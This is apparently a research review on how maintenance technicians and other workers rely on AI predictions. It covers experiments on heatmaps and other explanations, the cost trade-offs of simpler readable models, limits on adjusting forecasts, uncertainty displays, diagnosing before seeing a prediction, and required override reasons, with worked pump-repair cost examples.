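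The heatmaps prevented around ten wrong overrides per worker, but only about half a wrong acceptance. Based on the AI's accuracy on its own, it misjudged five of the 200 boards, missing two defects and flagging three sound boards. A typical worker therefore made about 13 mistakes without heatmaps, nearly all of them wrong overrides, and about three with them. The finding that heatmaps helped workers catch the AI's mistakes is statistically significant, but it comes from only the five boards the AI misjudged.

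This is the clearest support so far for the claim that second-guessing reduces the benefits of AI. The AI alone made five mistakes, and workers who saw only its score did much worse. Of the workers who also saw heatmaps explaining the score, 73% did better than the AI alone.

Still, these numbers can't be applied directly to maintenance. Anyone can see a missing component once they know where to look, but a failure prediction is about something that hasn't happened yet. The workers also had only about ten seconds per board, so the heatmap probably helped partly by saving them from searching the whole picture. A technician at a pump usually has longer. Also, 14% of the boards were defective, which is more than the workers would normally see, though the rate was the same for both groups.

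Heatmaps made the radiologists less likely to override correct predictions but more likely to accept wrong ones. The second change could be chance, because it is small and again comes from about five X-rays. If it is real, the heatmaps mainly made the radiologists agree with the AI more, which improved their accuracy because the AI was right about nine out of ten X-rays.

How often does an AI have to be right for such a shift to help? With the heatmap, radiologists followed 9.7 percentage points more of the correct predictions and 6.9 points more of the wrong ones. If q is the share of predictions that are correct, mistakes go down when

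9.7 × q > 6.9 × (1 − q)

which is true for any q above about 42%. Many maintenance alerts are less precise than that, though for a technician the cost of each mistake matters more than the number. Take the 67 pump alerts, of which 18 were correct, and suppose technicians respond to an explanation as the radiologists did. With a $2,000 repair and a $20,000 breakdown, they avoid about $31,000 in losses from ignored failures and spend about $7,000 more on needless repairs. With an $8,000 repair, they avoid about $21,000 and spend about $27,000. So an explanation that does nothing except make people more compliant can still save money, but only where following the alerts was already the right policy.

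### Experiments on maintenance decisions

The results are less encouraging, and much less certain, for tasks closer to maintenance. In *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe (2021) asked 24 chemical engineering students at the University of Toronto to judge whether a valve, pump or cooler in a simulated hydraulic system was normal, slightly faulty or failed. A decision aid suggested an answer each time and was wrong in eight of the 48 cases. In four of these, it had used a reading that the company's rules did not include, and in the other four it had given too much weight to a reading that was probably noisy.

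Each student worked through four blocks of 12 cases. In one block they saw only the aid's answer and the sensor data. In the others they also saw the weight of each reading, the if-then rules behind the answer, or both. None of these displays significantly affected how often students gave the right answer, followed correct advice or rejected wrong advice. Trust, confidence, workload and response time didn't change significantly either.

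The experiment was too small to show that such explanations are useless. When students could see the weights, their estimated odds of correctly following the aid were 61% higher than with no explanation, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). The test of whether explanations help people reject bad advice was even weaker, because the aid gave each student only two wrong answers per block.

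The students may also have had little need for explanations, because the researchers had taught them to work out the company's answer themselves by reading five values, comparing them with given limits and averaging the resulting probabilities. Someone who does that can see that the aid is wrong without knowing why. The weights were also partly artificial, because the researchers had simplified the model and set its weights by hand so that people could follow them.

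Jamieson also worked on two later experiments with more positive results, which Gentile summarises in *Publications*. In each, 24 participants used a machine-learning aid to maintain a hydraulic system. In the 2023 experiment, normative explanations, which show normal ranges, lowered decision time and workload. When participants also got contrastive explanations, they became better at telling the aid's correct estimates from its incorrect ones. For a plant, that improvement can reduce wrong overrides without increasing wrong acceptances.

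The 2025 follow-up added counterfactuals. Participants raised fewer false alarms and may have decided faster with less effort. But Gentile advises caution about these benefits, and the summary's title calls the improvements in reliance "minor". Three kinds of explanation on one screen may be near the limit of what people can use.

Contrasts may help where feature weights don't because they give people a rival diagnosis to compare with the data, while a list of weights describes a calculation. That would fit both sets of results, but no one has compared the two kinds of explanation directly on this task with enough people to be sure.

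Only one of these maintenance experiments involved people from the shop floor, and it was also the smallest. In *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*, Apak (2026) tested two interfaces with three experienced press-line operators in the car industry. Both interfaces showed warnings about four faults in a simulated hydraulic press, based on real sensor data. One gave only a message and an error code, while the other added causes, an indication of confidence and a recommended repair.

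Apak writes that the operators had steadier trust and were more aware of the situation with the explanations, but gives no figures for trust, accuracy or response time, so it is unclear whether their decisions improved. The operators also met the same four faults on both interfaces, so they may have recognised some of them the second time. Because the fuller interface gave instructions as well as explanations, their effects cannot be separated.

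Apak gives no numbers but observes that operators could react badly to seemingly correct warnings if these disrupted the flow of work. Explaining the fault would not help with that, because the operators objected to the interruption.

Extra information also takes time to read. In *Evaluating Technicians’ Workload and Performance in Diagnosis for Corrective Maintenance* (2024), students with no experience of such repairs looked for faulty parts in a model of a machine-tool circuit. Fifteen of them followed a fault tree, a fixed sequence of checks that leads to the cause. Another 15 saw a list of parts with the probability that each had failed, supposedly calculated by AI. The fault-tree group took 477 seconds on average, 15% less than the other group's 563.

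The experiment mostly measured how long it takes to use one display instead of the other, so it doesn't show that fault trees diagnose better than AI. The probabilities were random numbers, arranged so that both groups would need eight attempts, which meant the AI list couldn't save anyone a step. A longer analysis of the students' steps suggested that showing only two options would be quicker. The mining experts who preferred the most detailed display might not have worked best with it.

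Many papers cover explanations in maintenance, but their number is a poor guide to how much has been tested. *Human-in-the-Loop XAI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) reviews 63 journal articles, published between 2019 and early 2025, on explainable systems that keep a person involved. It finds little empirical work on generative AI in this field and concludes that explanations have to fit the workflow and mental demands of maintenance staff. The Toronto experiments and Apak's had 75 participants in total, three of whom were press-line operators.

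### Explanations of wrong advice

Researchers have run far more experiments on explanations outside maintenance, and many of the results are discouraging. Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, ran five experiments on personnel selection with 1,403 students and human-resources employees. Wrong advice from an AI made people's decisions worse, and explaining the advice did not prevent this.

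Heatmaps also have a mixed record, despite the result at Siemens. *How explainable AI affects human performance* reviews 68 user studies of heatmaps for image classification. The heatmaps sometimes improved people's performance, but they often made no difference or did harm. They helped less often when people had to judge the image itself than when they had to judge the AI. A technician has to judge both whether a bearing is cracked and whether to trust the model.

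Reviews that cover more kinds of automation come to similar conclusions. Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, collected 46 randomised experiments on disclosing information about an automated system to its users and found little evidence that disclosure helps in general. This finding is provisional because the statistical analysis was unfinished and had not yet checked for publication bias. Of the 46 experiments, 38 measured trust and only 30 measured task performance.

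Explanations can improve people's understanding of a system, or how well they calibrate their trust in it, while making their performance worse. Rajabiyazdi and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Adhikari and others in which people reported understanding a system better when they got more information about it, but performed worse with any information than with none. In another 2019 experiment, by Skraaning and Jamieson, disclosure was associated with better calibrated trust and worse performance. Rajabiyazdi and colleagues also cite older studies in which disclosure improved both. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) also describes the findings on task performance as inconsistent. When researchers pool the experiments, people perform clearly better with explained AI advice than with no advice, but only slightly better than with the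 same advice unexplained.

Explanations could mislead people in several ways. Someone may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, or may spend the available time reading it instead of looking at the machine. An explanation can also accurately describe how the model reached a wrong prediction. If a model wrongly predicts a bearing failure because its vibration sensor is loose, a chart may accurately show that the prediction was based on vibration, but to a hurried technician it looks like confirmation that the bearing is failing.

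### What the technician can check

These results are easier to reconcile if an explanation is treated as evidence. It helps someone tell good predictions from bad ones only if it looks different in the two cases. Take the 67 pump alerts again, and suppose that each comes with an explanation that the technician can check against the pump, such as a vibration peak at the frequency of a damaged outer ring. The check supports 16 of the 18 correct alerts and only 10 of the 49 false ones:

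| | Will fail | Will not fail | Share that will fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check supports the alert | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| Check does not support it | 2 | 39 | 5% |

At a repair threshold of 10%, the technician should repair the 26 pumps in the first row and leave the other 41 running. The repairs cost $52,000 and the two breakdowns cost $40,000, for a total of $92,000. Repairing all 67 pumps would have cost $134,000, so the explanations saved $42,000, minus the cost of the checks.

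Now suppose that the explanation is a fluent paragraph that sounds reasonable for 17 of the correct alerts and 46 of the false ones. Of the 63 pumps with a reasonable-sounding paragraph, 17 will fail. That is 27%, the same precision that the alerts had without any explanation. Reading the paragraph may make a technician more confident, but it doesn't help them tell correct alerts from false ones.

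The Siemens heatmap was close to the first case. It marked a spot on the board, and participants could compare that spot with a picture of a faultless board to see whether the component was missing. People recruited online with no experience of the work could do this too, and heatmaps improved their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers. A highlighted shadow on an X-ray is harder to check, because the radiologist can't open the chest and the shadow may look like a lesion whether or not it is one. The reasons given for recommending a job applicant usually can't be compared with anything. This account fits the experiments, but they were not designed to test it, and they differ in other ways.

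Maintenance predictions also vary in how easily technicians can check them. A technician who reads that a seal is leaking can go and look. One who reads that a gearbox has 30 days left because of a subtle change in several sensor readings may open it and find nothing unusual, even if the prediction is right. Bearings are somewhere in between, because a technician can do the calculation above but needs a vibration meter and the bearing's dimensions.

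Even a feature attribution can help a technician decide what to check. If nearly all the predicted risk comes from one sensor, it makes sense to see whether that sensor is loose. The attribution also shows which readings the model has already used, which can keep a technician from treating the same vibration as additional evidence.

Explanations that can be checked can also mislead technicians, because an explanation can be wrong when the prediction is right. Senoner and colleagues acknowledge that explanation methods can be unreliable and lead to misleading conclusions. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a pump will fail, but the explanation blames the bearing when the fault is in the coupling. The technician opens the bearing, finds nothing wrong with it and closes the alert. Without the explanation, the technician might have looked at the whole pump. In the table above, two of the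 18 correct alerts failed the check. If six had failed, trusting the check would have cost more than ignoring it.

*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) reports that additional information on a display improved people's performance only when the system also recommended a decision. If that holds for maintenance, a dashboard of normal ranges and trends may not help technicians much unless it also suggests a next step, such as checking the coupling before Friday.

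Explanations might also affect how well technicians diagnose faults without the model. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) compared two kinds of explanation in a study of 628 people. Ordinary explanations only justified the AI's choice, while contrastive ones explained how it differed from the answer a person would probably give. People who saw the contrastive explanations became better at deciding on their own than people who saw the ordinary ones, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate. For the bearing alert, a contrastive explanation might be that the noise sounds like a misaligned shaft, but misalignment would not cause a peak at 64 hertz. A new technician could use that rule on the next pump, whether or not it had an alert. The experiment wasn't about maintenance, so it doesn't show whether the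 lesson would last in a workshop.

### What is a simpler model worth?

The explanations discussed so far are added to models too complex for anyone to read. The alternative is a model people can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a weighted sum of a few sensor readings. Its explanation is the calculation itself, so it can't misrepresent how the model works. However, simpler models are often less accurate.

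Hughes, Perinpanayagam and Ball (2025), in *Cost-Efficiency and Cost-Effectiveness of XAI in Predictive Maintenance*, calculated when the exchange pays. They assume that an explanation makes each repair cheaper, for instance because the technician doesn't have to search for the fault. If a repair normally costs R, a repair with an explanation costs α × R, where α is below 1. With TP correct alerts and FP false ones, and a breakdown cost of B, a plant that acts on every alert saves

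saving = TP × (B − α × R) − FP × α × R

One example uses published results on engine faults. For one type of fault, a neural network had a precision of 99.9%, and a simple linear model had 64.7%. With the linear model, a workshop does about 1.55 repairs (1 / 0.647) for every real fault. The explanations would have to cut the cost of each repair by 35.3%, to 64.7% of the normal price, for the workshop to spend no more than it would with a perfect model.

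That is a lot to expect from an explanation. Knowing that the outer ring is damaged may save an hour of diagnosis, but the new bearing costs the same and the line still has to stop. Hughes and colleagues calculate how much explanations would have to save, but don't measure how much they actually save.

They also simulated remaining-life predictions for 300 components from two models, a more accurate opaque one and a less accurate explainable one. A component counted as failing if its life ended within 14 days. When a repair cost half as much as a breakdown, explanations had to make repairs 37% cheaper for the explainable model to match the opaque one. When a repair cost less than 22% as much as a breakdown, no saving on repairs was large enough.

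The reason for that lower limit is clearer with the pumps. Acting on all 67 of the original model's alerts saves $226,000 compared with letting all 20 failing pumps break down. A readable model that caught 15 of the 20 failures and raised 60 false alarms would save $150,000 at $2,000 per repair. It would match the original model only if its explanations cut the cost of a repair to about $990. If it caught only 11 failures, it would save less than the original model even if every repair were free, because 11 × $20,000 is only $220,000. When repairs are cheap compared with breakdowns, missed failures matter most, and an explanation can't help with a failure that the model didn't predict. Repairs cost well under 22% of the cost of a breakdown in both the pump example and Harris and Yellen's truck fleet. The limit will be different for other pairs of models, but the problem is likely to be common,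 because plants tend to buy predictive maintenance where breakdowns are expensive.

The calculation understates the value of simple models because it assumes that the plant repairs every machine with an alert, so the explanation never helps anyone decide which alerts to ignore. If technicians who can read the model's rules recognised 50 of its 60 false alarms and still repaired all 15 failing pumps, the readable model would save $250,000, more than the original model saves when technicians repair every pump it flags. Hughes and colleagues also give a version in which a false alarm costs only an inspection, which makes a weaker model easier to justify. If an inspection costs a tenth as much as a repair, the readable pump model saves money as long as a repair costs less than 71% as much as a breakdown, compared with 20% when every false alarm leads to a repair.

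In another respect, the calculation overstates the benefit of readable models, because it assumes that the more accurate model comes with no explanation. The Siemens workers got heatmaps for an opaque model without any loss of accuracy. A plant can also use inspections instead of explanations. If technicians inspect all 67 pumps that the original model flags, at $200 each, and repair the 18 that are failing, they save about $311,000, which is more than the readable model saves even with its false alarms removed. But inspecting a gearbox at the top of a wind turbine takes a crew, a climb and a day without wind, so a readable model is more likely to be worth its extra mistakes there.

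## What else, besides explanations, changes how far technicians rely on predictions?

A plant can let technicians adjust the predicted number, show them how uncertain it is, or ask for their own diagnosis first, all without changing the model or its explanations. It can also build their knowledge into the model or make them justify an override.

Most of these measures lead people to follow the model more often, which helps only when the model is right, so they can raise trust without improving decisions. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an experiment in which dermatologists who trusted the AI more were better at accepting correct advice but worse at keeping a correct diagnosis when the advice was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues found the same pattern among online participants.

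### Letting people change the prediction a little

If people reject a model because they know it will sometimes be wrong, they may accept it once they can correct it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. Participants predicted high school students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test and could earn a bonus for accuracy. They had to choose beforehand between their own forecasts and those of a statistical model. The researchers told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

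Some participants had to take the model's forecasts as they were, while others could change them within limits. The table shows how many chose the model in a laboratory experiment with 288 people and an online one with 816:

| Changes allowed | Chose the model, laboratory | Chose the model, online |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Up to 2 percentiles | not tested | 68% |
| Up to 5 percentiles | not tested | 71% |
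| Up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Any change, but to only 10 of 20 forecasts | 73% | not tested |

Letting participants change the forecasts very slightly worked about as well as letting them make larger changes. Participants who could change the forecasts also made smaller errors than those who couldn't, because more of them used the model.

Adjusting the model's forecasts did not make them more accurate. In a third experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues assigned each of 818 online participants a method for their first ten forecasts. Those who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged did clearly better than those who could adjust them freely. They also did slightly better than those who could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, though that difference could be due to chance. For the next ten forecasts, participants chose their own method. Those who made limited adjustments were off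 by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as those who used the model alone (18.2). Those who adjusted freely were off by 20.3, and those who ignored the model by 24.5.

In maintenance, a planner might be allowed to move a predicted failure date by up to three days. But the participants in these experiments saw the same nine facts about each student as the model did. A technician, however, may know that a bearing will fail in four days because its oil line is blocked, when the model predicts 30. With a three-day limit, the earliest date the technician could enter is day 27. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that tight limits may not help when people know something important that the model doesn't. A plant could keep the limit for ordinary adjustments and lift it for anyone who reports a specific fact, such as the blocked line.

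Technicians either repair a pump or leave it running, so they can't adjust the decision slightly. The closest equivalent is to let them override a limited number of predictions, just as some participants could change 10 out of 20 forecasts. Such a limit makes little sense in a month when 21 sensors have come loose, because technicians may need to override more predictions than it allows.

A badly chosen limit on adjusting forecasts can also make things worse. Fildes and colleagues found that small adjustments to sales forecasts seldom help, so Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues (2011) tested a ban on them in *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems*. In the experiment, 130 business students forecast demand for a product over 41 months, nine of which had a sales promotion that the software's forecast didn't account for. One group could not make small changes, another got advice to adjust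 the forecast only in promotion months, and a third had neither restrictions nor advice.

| | Average size of a change | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction or advice | 23.2% | 23.4% |
| Small changes banned | 31.2% | 27.1% |
| Advice | 16.9% | 23.4% |
| Software alone | none | 22.4% |

When the system rejected a small change in an ordinary month, students made a larger one instead about a third of the time, and 93% of those larger changes reduced accuracy. The ban on small changes also discouraged them from adjusting in promotion months, when they should have. The advice was sound, but students who wanted to make a change in an ordinary month went against it 77% of the time. A planner who is not allowed to move a repair by less than a week might likewise move it by eight days.

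Experiments on control over actual maintenance predictions are harder to find. Van Oudenhoven planned some that would vary how much control people have and how the system phrases its advice. They would run first online and then, if possible, with companies.

Temporarily requiring people to use an algorithm can also increase their reliance on it. In *How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption*, Cao et al. studied workers who booked teachers for sales leads (potential customers). Some workers had to let an algorithm do the booking during the experiment, which raised their use of it by 15.8 percentage points in the month afterwards. They also used it more for high-quality leads. The researchers attribute the increase mainly to learning, since people who have to use an algorithm for every case see how well it performs. According to Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force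 employees to use AI*, workers whose sales improved more during the compulsory period were more likely to keep using the algorithm.

A maintenance crew would learn this way only if it could see whether the alerts were right. It could do so during a month of compulsory inspections, but not if it spent the month replacing seals without looking at them.

### A date, a range or a probability

Suppose a model predicts that each of two bearings will fail in 30 days. For one, it gives a 90% chance of failure between days 27 and 33. For the other, the 90% range is days 5 to 55. The next planned stop is in 21 days.

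If the possible failure dates follow a bell curve, the bearing with the narrow range will almost certainly last until the stop. The one with the wide range has a 28% chance of failing before it. With a $2,000 repair and a $20,000 breakdown, waiting for the stop adds an expected cost of

0.28 × ($20,000 − $2,000) ≈ $5,000

so it is worth paying up to about $5,000 to stop the line early for that bearing, and practically nothing for the other. A planner who sees only "30 days" would treat the two alike. Prakash, Vuckovic and Amin, who work on failure prediction at Collins Aerospace, similarly argue that the confidence interval around a life estimate should affect the decision, along with the costs of acting and of not acting.

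A range might also make a model's errors easier to forgive. If the bearing fails on day 26, a forecast of "30 days" is wrong but one of "20 to 40 days" is right. That could matter because Dietvorst and Bharti found that people care a lot about whether a forecast is exactly right.

*Effects of Uncertainty and Cognitive Load on User Trust* (Zhou, Arshad and colleagues, 2017) reports the experiment closest to maintenance. In it, 33 researchers and nine administrative staff planned inspections of a water network. Each participant compared two models that predicted pipe failures, chose one, and estimated the length of pipe to inspect. A simulated assistant recommended an answer. Some charts showed each model's performance as a single line, and others showed a band of uncertainty around it. While doing the task, participants also had to remember a number with three to nine digits.

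Zhou and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty raises trust when people have attention to spare and lowers it when they don't. The evidence that it lowers trust is stronger. Participants who had to remember nine digits trusted the assistant less when the chart showed non-overlapping uncertainty bands than when it showed no bands. With three digits to remember, the significant difference was between overlapping and non-overlapping bands, which doesn't establish that bands raised trust compared with a plain line. They report trust but not the quality of the inspection plans. For a workshop, the result is a reason to keep the display simple for a technician dealing with three breakdowns and leave the full graph to a planner with time to study it.

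People may also dislike seeing uncertainty. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants were less confident in their decisions when they could see how uncertain a forecast was, and they found that part of the display frustrating. Their confidence was not significantly related to how well they did the task, so the drop doesn't mean that their decisions got worse. People who become less sure of a forecast that really is uncertain have understood the display.

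Uncertainty displays might help most by letting trust vary from one prediction to the next. In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, pharmacists used an AI aid that checked whether a bottle contained the right pills. When they saw a plot of the aid's uncertainty, their trust depended less on earlier cases and more on the current one. If technicians respond the same way, a run of false alerts about seals would do less damage to their trust in a bearing alert with a narrow uncertainty range.

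Weather forecasting provides better evidence on decisions. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn in which adding a probability to public forecasts improved people's decisions and made them more likely to follow advice to evacuate. A probability also suits maintenance, because the technician can compare it directly with the repair threshold. But it has to match how often the predictions turn out to be right. If a model's "90%" ranges contain only 60% of the actual failure dates, planners will wait too long in some cases and have false confidence in the rest.

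### Diagnosing before looking at the prediction

People who see a prediction before making their own tend to stay close to it. In the laboratory experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who saw the model's forecast first ended up 8 percentiles away from it on average, compared with 19 for those who forecast without seeing it. Seeing the forecast first improved participants' accuracy because the model was better than they were.

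The case for asking technicians first is that their agreement with the model then means something. Suppose a pump's fault can be in any of four parts. The model names the right part 80% of the time, a technician does so 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the technician diagnoses first, the two name the same part in 58% of cases:

- Both are right in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of cases.
- Both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of cases, and in a third of these (2%) they name the same wrong part.

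When the technician and the model agree, they are right 56 times out of 58, or 97%, and the planner can order the part. The other 42% of pumps get a closer look. If the technician sees the model's answer first and goes along with it, they always agree, but the diagnosis is right only 80% of the time.

In practice, a technician's errors and a model's are seldom independent, since the same vibration sensor can mislead both. People also tend to defend an answer once they have given it. This may partly explain why Schemmer and colleagues' participants, who all answered before seeing the advice, rejected so much of it when it was correct. No group in that experiment saw the advice first, so it can't show how much the order mattered.

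An alert usually sends the technician to the machine, so the alert itself can't be hidden, but the system can hide the suspected part and the predicted risk until the technician has entered a diagnosis. Diagnosing 67 pumps this way, at 20 minutes each, would take about 22 hours, more than half of one technician's week. A plant that can't spare the time could do this only for expensive repairs, or for trainees, who need practice at diagnosis. Hiding anything would be reckless if the fault could destroy the machine within the hour.

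### Building technicians' knowledge into the model

*Scalable and Data-Driven Decision Support in the Maintenance, Repair, and Overhaul Process*, by Zhu, Ebel and colleagues, describes a decision-support system for repairing gas turbine parts, developed with Siemens Energy. A manual lists the right repair for common kinds of damage. Engineers decide the rest from experience, and their decisions enter the manual only every year or two. The system learns from those decisions and suggests whether to use a part as it is, repair it or scrap it.

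The engineers had asked for suggestions they could revise, and the system lets them correct a prediction and uses the correction to retrain the model. It also favours cautious suggestions. For example, with a 30% threshold, it suggests scrapping a part that the model gives a 40% chance of being fine, a 22% chance of needing repair and a 38% chance of being scrap. On company data, this rule cut the share of predictions that understated the damage from 8% to 5%, with almost no loss of overall accuracy. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy and speed, but not whether the option to make corrections changed engineers' trust or how often they followed the suggestions.

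Training a model on engineers' corrections also has risks. When an engineer scraps a blade, the correction records only an opinion, because nobody will find out whether the blade would have lasted. If the engineers are too cautious, retraining will make the model too cautious. Frequent retraining can also unsettle users, as it did the logistics experts in *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI*.

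In *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi tested another form of participation in a field experiment at a Japanese drinks vending machine business, where an algorithm advised workers on which products to stock in each machine. The workers had an incentive to raise sales but were reluctant to follow the advice. According to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2022), they gave the extra work as the main reason, and high performers were more likely to ignore the algorithm. When the algorithm used the workers' own sales forecasts for new products as its starting values, some workers began to follow it, and high performers were then more likely than others to do so.

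A failure model could use technicians' estimates in a similar way. Suppose technicians expect a new type of seal to last 5,000 hours, and the plant gives their estimate the same weight as four observed failures. If the seals that fail last 8,000 hours on average, the model's estimate after n failures is

(4 × 5,000 + n × 8,000) / (4 + n)

The model's estimate is 6,500 hours after four failures and 7,700 after 36. The technicians' opinion has the most influence while the model has little data, and it loses influence if the records contradict it. But if technicians give a low estimate because they fear blame for a breakdown, the model will start with the same bias.

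Researchers, managers or senior employees use PrimaVera's human factors framework to examine how maintenance staff experience a decision process, which requires only their time. The project describes better motivation and decisions as potential benefits but reports no measured effects on reliance. It also lists a 2024 analysis by Vermeulen of an intervention with data ambassadors, a term that usually means employees who help their colleagues work with data. An ambassador could answer the questions that the US mechanics had nobody to ask, but PrimaVera gives no figures on whether ambassadors change how often technicians follow predictions.

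### Reasons, automatic work orders and shared targets

Requiring a reason for each override makes people stop and consider whether they have one. In Goodwin's earlier experiment, *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (2000), accuracy improved when people had to record a reason for changing the software's forecast, and also when the forecast stood unless they explicitly asked to change it. Goodwin and colleagues report that requiring a reason reduced unnecessary changes without reducing useful ones. *Against your better judgment?*, which combines a survey of 149 forecasters with four company case studies, also recommends written justifications.

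In the pump example, 21 of the 67 flagged pumps have a loose sensor, and leaving those alone saves $22,000 after the cost of one breakdown. If technicians also close ten of the other alerts on hunches no better than chance, the plant saves $20,000 in repairs but has 3.7 more breakdowns on average, for a net loss of about $54,000. A rule that stops only the hunches avoids that loss. If the form is so tedious that technicians stop overriding altogether, the plant avoids the loss but gives up the $22,000 saving. If technicians never acted on hunches, the form has no benefit and may still discourage justified overrides.

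A short form with an option such as "sounds wrong, will inspect today" would let technicians record suspicions that are hard to put into words. Asking them for a reason before an expensive repair that follows an alert would also help. Otherwise, agreeing with the model is always easier, and it also looks safer in the records.

Automatic work orders go further by making the repair the default. *Designing for Human-Centred Decision Support Systems in PHM* (PHM is prognostics and health management, the field behind failure prediction) proposes matching the amount of human input to the reliability of the prediction. When uncertainty is high, the decision-maker would look for information beyond the system's output. This is a design framework, so it doesn't show that the approach works.

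The benefit depends mainly on how dangerous it is to wait. Take a $2,000 repair, a $10,000 breakdown and a reliable $300 inspection, and suppose the system orders a repair whenever the model puts the risk at 90%:

| | True risk 90% | True risk 60% |
|---|---|---|
| No machine fails before an inspection | Saves $100 | Loses $500 |
| A quarter of failing machines do | Saves $1,900 | Saves $700 |

The figures compare each automatic repair with inspecting the machine first. If the crew can inspect in time, automatic repairs save little when the model is right and lose more when it is overconfident. If waiting is dangerous, automatic repairs are worthwhile even with an overconfident model. An automatic order for an inspection or a returnable spare part is less risky because a person still looks at the machine before anyone replaces a part.

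Automatic orders also change which alerts technicians see. If the system handles the ten most certain of the 67 pump alerts, nine of them correct, the remaining 57 include only nine failing pumps. Precision among the alerts left to technicians falls from 27% to 16%, and they could reasonably conclude that the model has got worse. A plant should therefore show them the results of the automatic repairs too.

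Shared targets address conflicting goals. A technician may have to keep repair hours down while a planner has to keep the line running, and a prediction that helps one can hurt the other. *Algorithm Aversion*, a field study of ridesharing drivers, points out that algorithms with system-wide goals can conflict with the incentives of the people who are supposed to follow them. This supports the view that conflicting goals are a problem, but the study concerns drivers' choice of location and doesn't test shared targets.

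If a plant does set a target, the share of alerts followed is a poor measure, because people can raise it by repairing healthy machines. The combined cost of inspections, repairs and breakdowns is better. But breakdowns are rare, so one crew's monthly cost will depend heavily on luck, and each technician has little influence over a whole plant's cost.

### Which measures have the strongest industrial evidence?

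None of these experiments tested working maintenance technicians. The ranking below therefore puts field experiments with working staff first, followed by experiments that measured decisions, then those that measured only trust or confidence:

| Rank | Measure | Best evidence | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Using workers' own forecasts in the model | Field experiment with vending machine staff (Kawaguchi) | Some workers began to follow the advice |
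| 2 | A period of compulsory use | Field experiment with staff booking teachers (Cao et al.) | Use rose by 15.8 points in the following month |
| 3 | Recorded reasons and defaults | Forecasting experiment, with support from company case studies | Better use of forecasts and better accuracy |
| 4 | Limited adjustment | Three experiments with about 1,900 laboratory and online participants (Dietvorst and colleagues) | More people used the model, with smaller errors |
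| 5 | Stated uncertainty | Pipe-failure experiment (Zhou and colleagues) and studies in health care | Mixed effects on trust and confidence |
| 6 | Diagnosis before prediction | Indirect comparisons in forecasting and review-spotting tasks | More independent answers, but possibly more rejected advice |
| 7 | Engineers' corrections, data ambassadors, automatic work orders, shared targets | System descriptions and proposals | No measured effect on technicians' reliance |

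Limited adjustment was tested in the largest experiments, but it ranks below recorded reasons because the participants knew nothing that the model didn't, whereas a technician who has seen the blocked oil line does. A rule requiring a recorded reason lets that technician move the date from day 30 to day 4.
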